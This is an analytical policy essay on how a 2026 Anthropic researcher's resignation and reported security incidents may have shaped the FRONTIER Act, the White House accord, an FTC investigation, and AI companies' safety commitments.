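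A proposal's subject can help show which of the two events prompted it. Rules on containment and incident reporting respond most naturally to the break-ins. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) notes that Coxon's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that by late November Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was adding audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement. She was also expanding the rules on reporting incidents, so both events may have influenced the text. But many other people were worried about self-improvement too, and Trahan had been questioning OpenAI about safety since 2024, when she and Elizabeth Warren relied on press reports about its testing.

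The bill's prospects now depend partly on the results of the November election, in which Democrats won majorities in both houses. Trahan may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about a nearby data centre from those frightened by Coxon.

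### Calls to slow down

Three days after the resignation became news, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to do this. Anthropic had already asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" in June, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, so the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon pushed them into it. On the day Coxon's posts spread, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described the companies as going "full speed ahead" even as they "practically beg for regulation or a global pause".

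Coxon therefore did not give executives the idea, but the publicity may have made them more willing to attach commitments to it, such as the promise to let outside evaluators into their companies. Testing this would require drafts of Amodei's essay from before 9 September. If those drafts already included the commitment, the summer's incidents are a better explanation.

### The White House accord and the FTC

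On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies signed what the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* calls the White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord came less than three weeks after Coxon resigned, but talks about voluntary standards had begun much earlier. By 1 July the White House was in "advanced talks" with AI companies, following an executive order in June, according to a Financial Times report that Lau and colleagues cite. So neither the resignation nor the Hugging Face attack can have started the negotiations. Either could have hastened them or changed the terms. Comparing the signed text with the draft standards the White House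 sent to the labs in July would be the best way to find out.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The inquiry began that summer, before Coxon resigned, so the resignation didn't prompt it. Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack didn't prompt it either.

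The incidents seem to have influenced what the FTC asked for. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, it could compare what a company told customers about safety with its internal records. Reporters have tried to make the same comparison for years, mostly without access to internal records.

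### Whether scrutiny makes companies promise less

Companies may make vaguer promises if reporters embarrass them over precise ones. The best evidence is OpenAI's compute pledge, which the company restated in broader terms after Fortune's report.

xAI may be another example, because it published its final safety framework after drawing criticism for a missed deadline. But critics disagree about whether that version was vaguer than the draft.

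Companies also weaken promises that nobody has accused them of breaking, such as Google's pledge on weapons and OpenAI's rules on persuasion. Promises become harder to keep as models improve and competitors catch up, which would produce the same pattern even without press coverage. A fair test would compare promises that reporters had checked with similar ones they had ignored, and see which the companies weakened more often.

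Some evidence points the other way. xAI has published model cards since critics objected that Grok 4 lacked one. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI asked Newsom for stronger rules under SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, including shutdown controls and independent audits. A company that wanted only to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for audits, although it might prefer legal requirements to its own promises because they would also bind its competitors.

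The law may discourage precise promises more than the press does. SB 53 penalises developers that don't follow their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the frameworks short. Anthropic's separate, thinner framework for SB 53 is consistent with this. OpenAI, however, promised the risk tiers that the Midas Project later accused it of ignoring. If OpenAI drops the tiers from the next revision of its Frontier Governance Framework, that would be much better evidence of this effect than anything so far. If it publishes them, the scrutiny will have worked as its supporters hoped.
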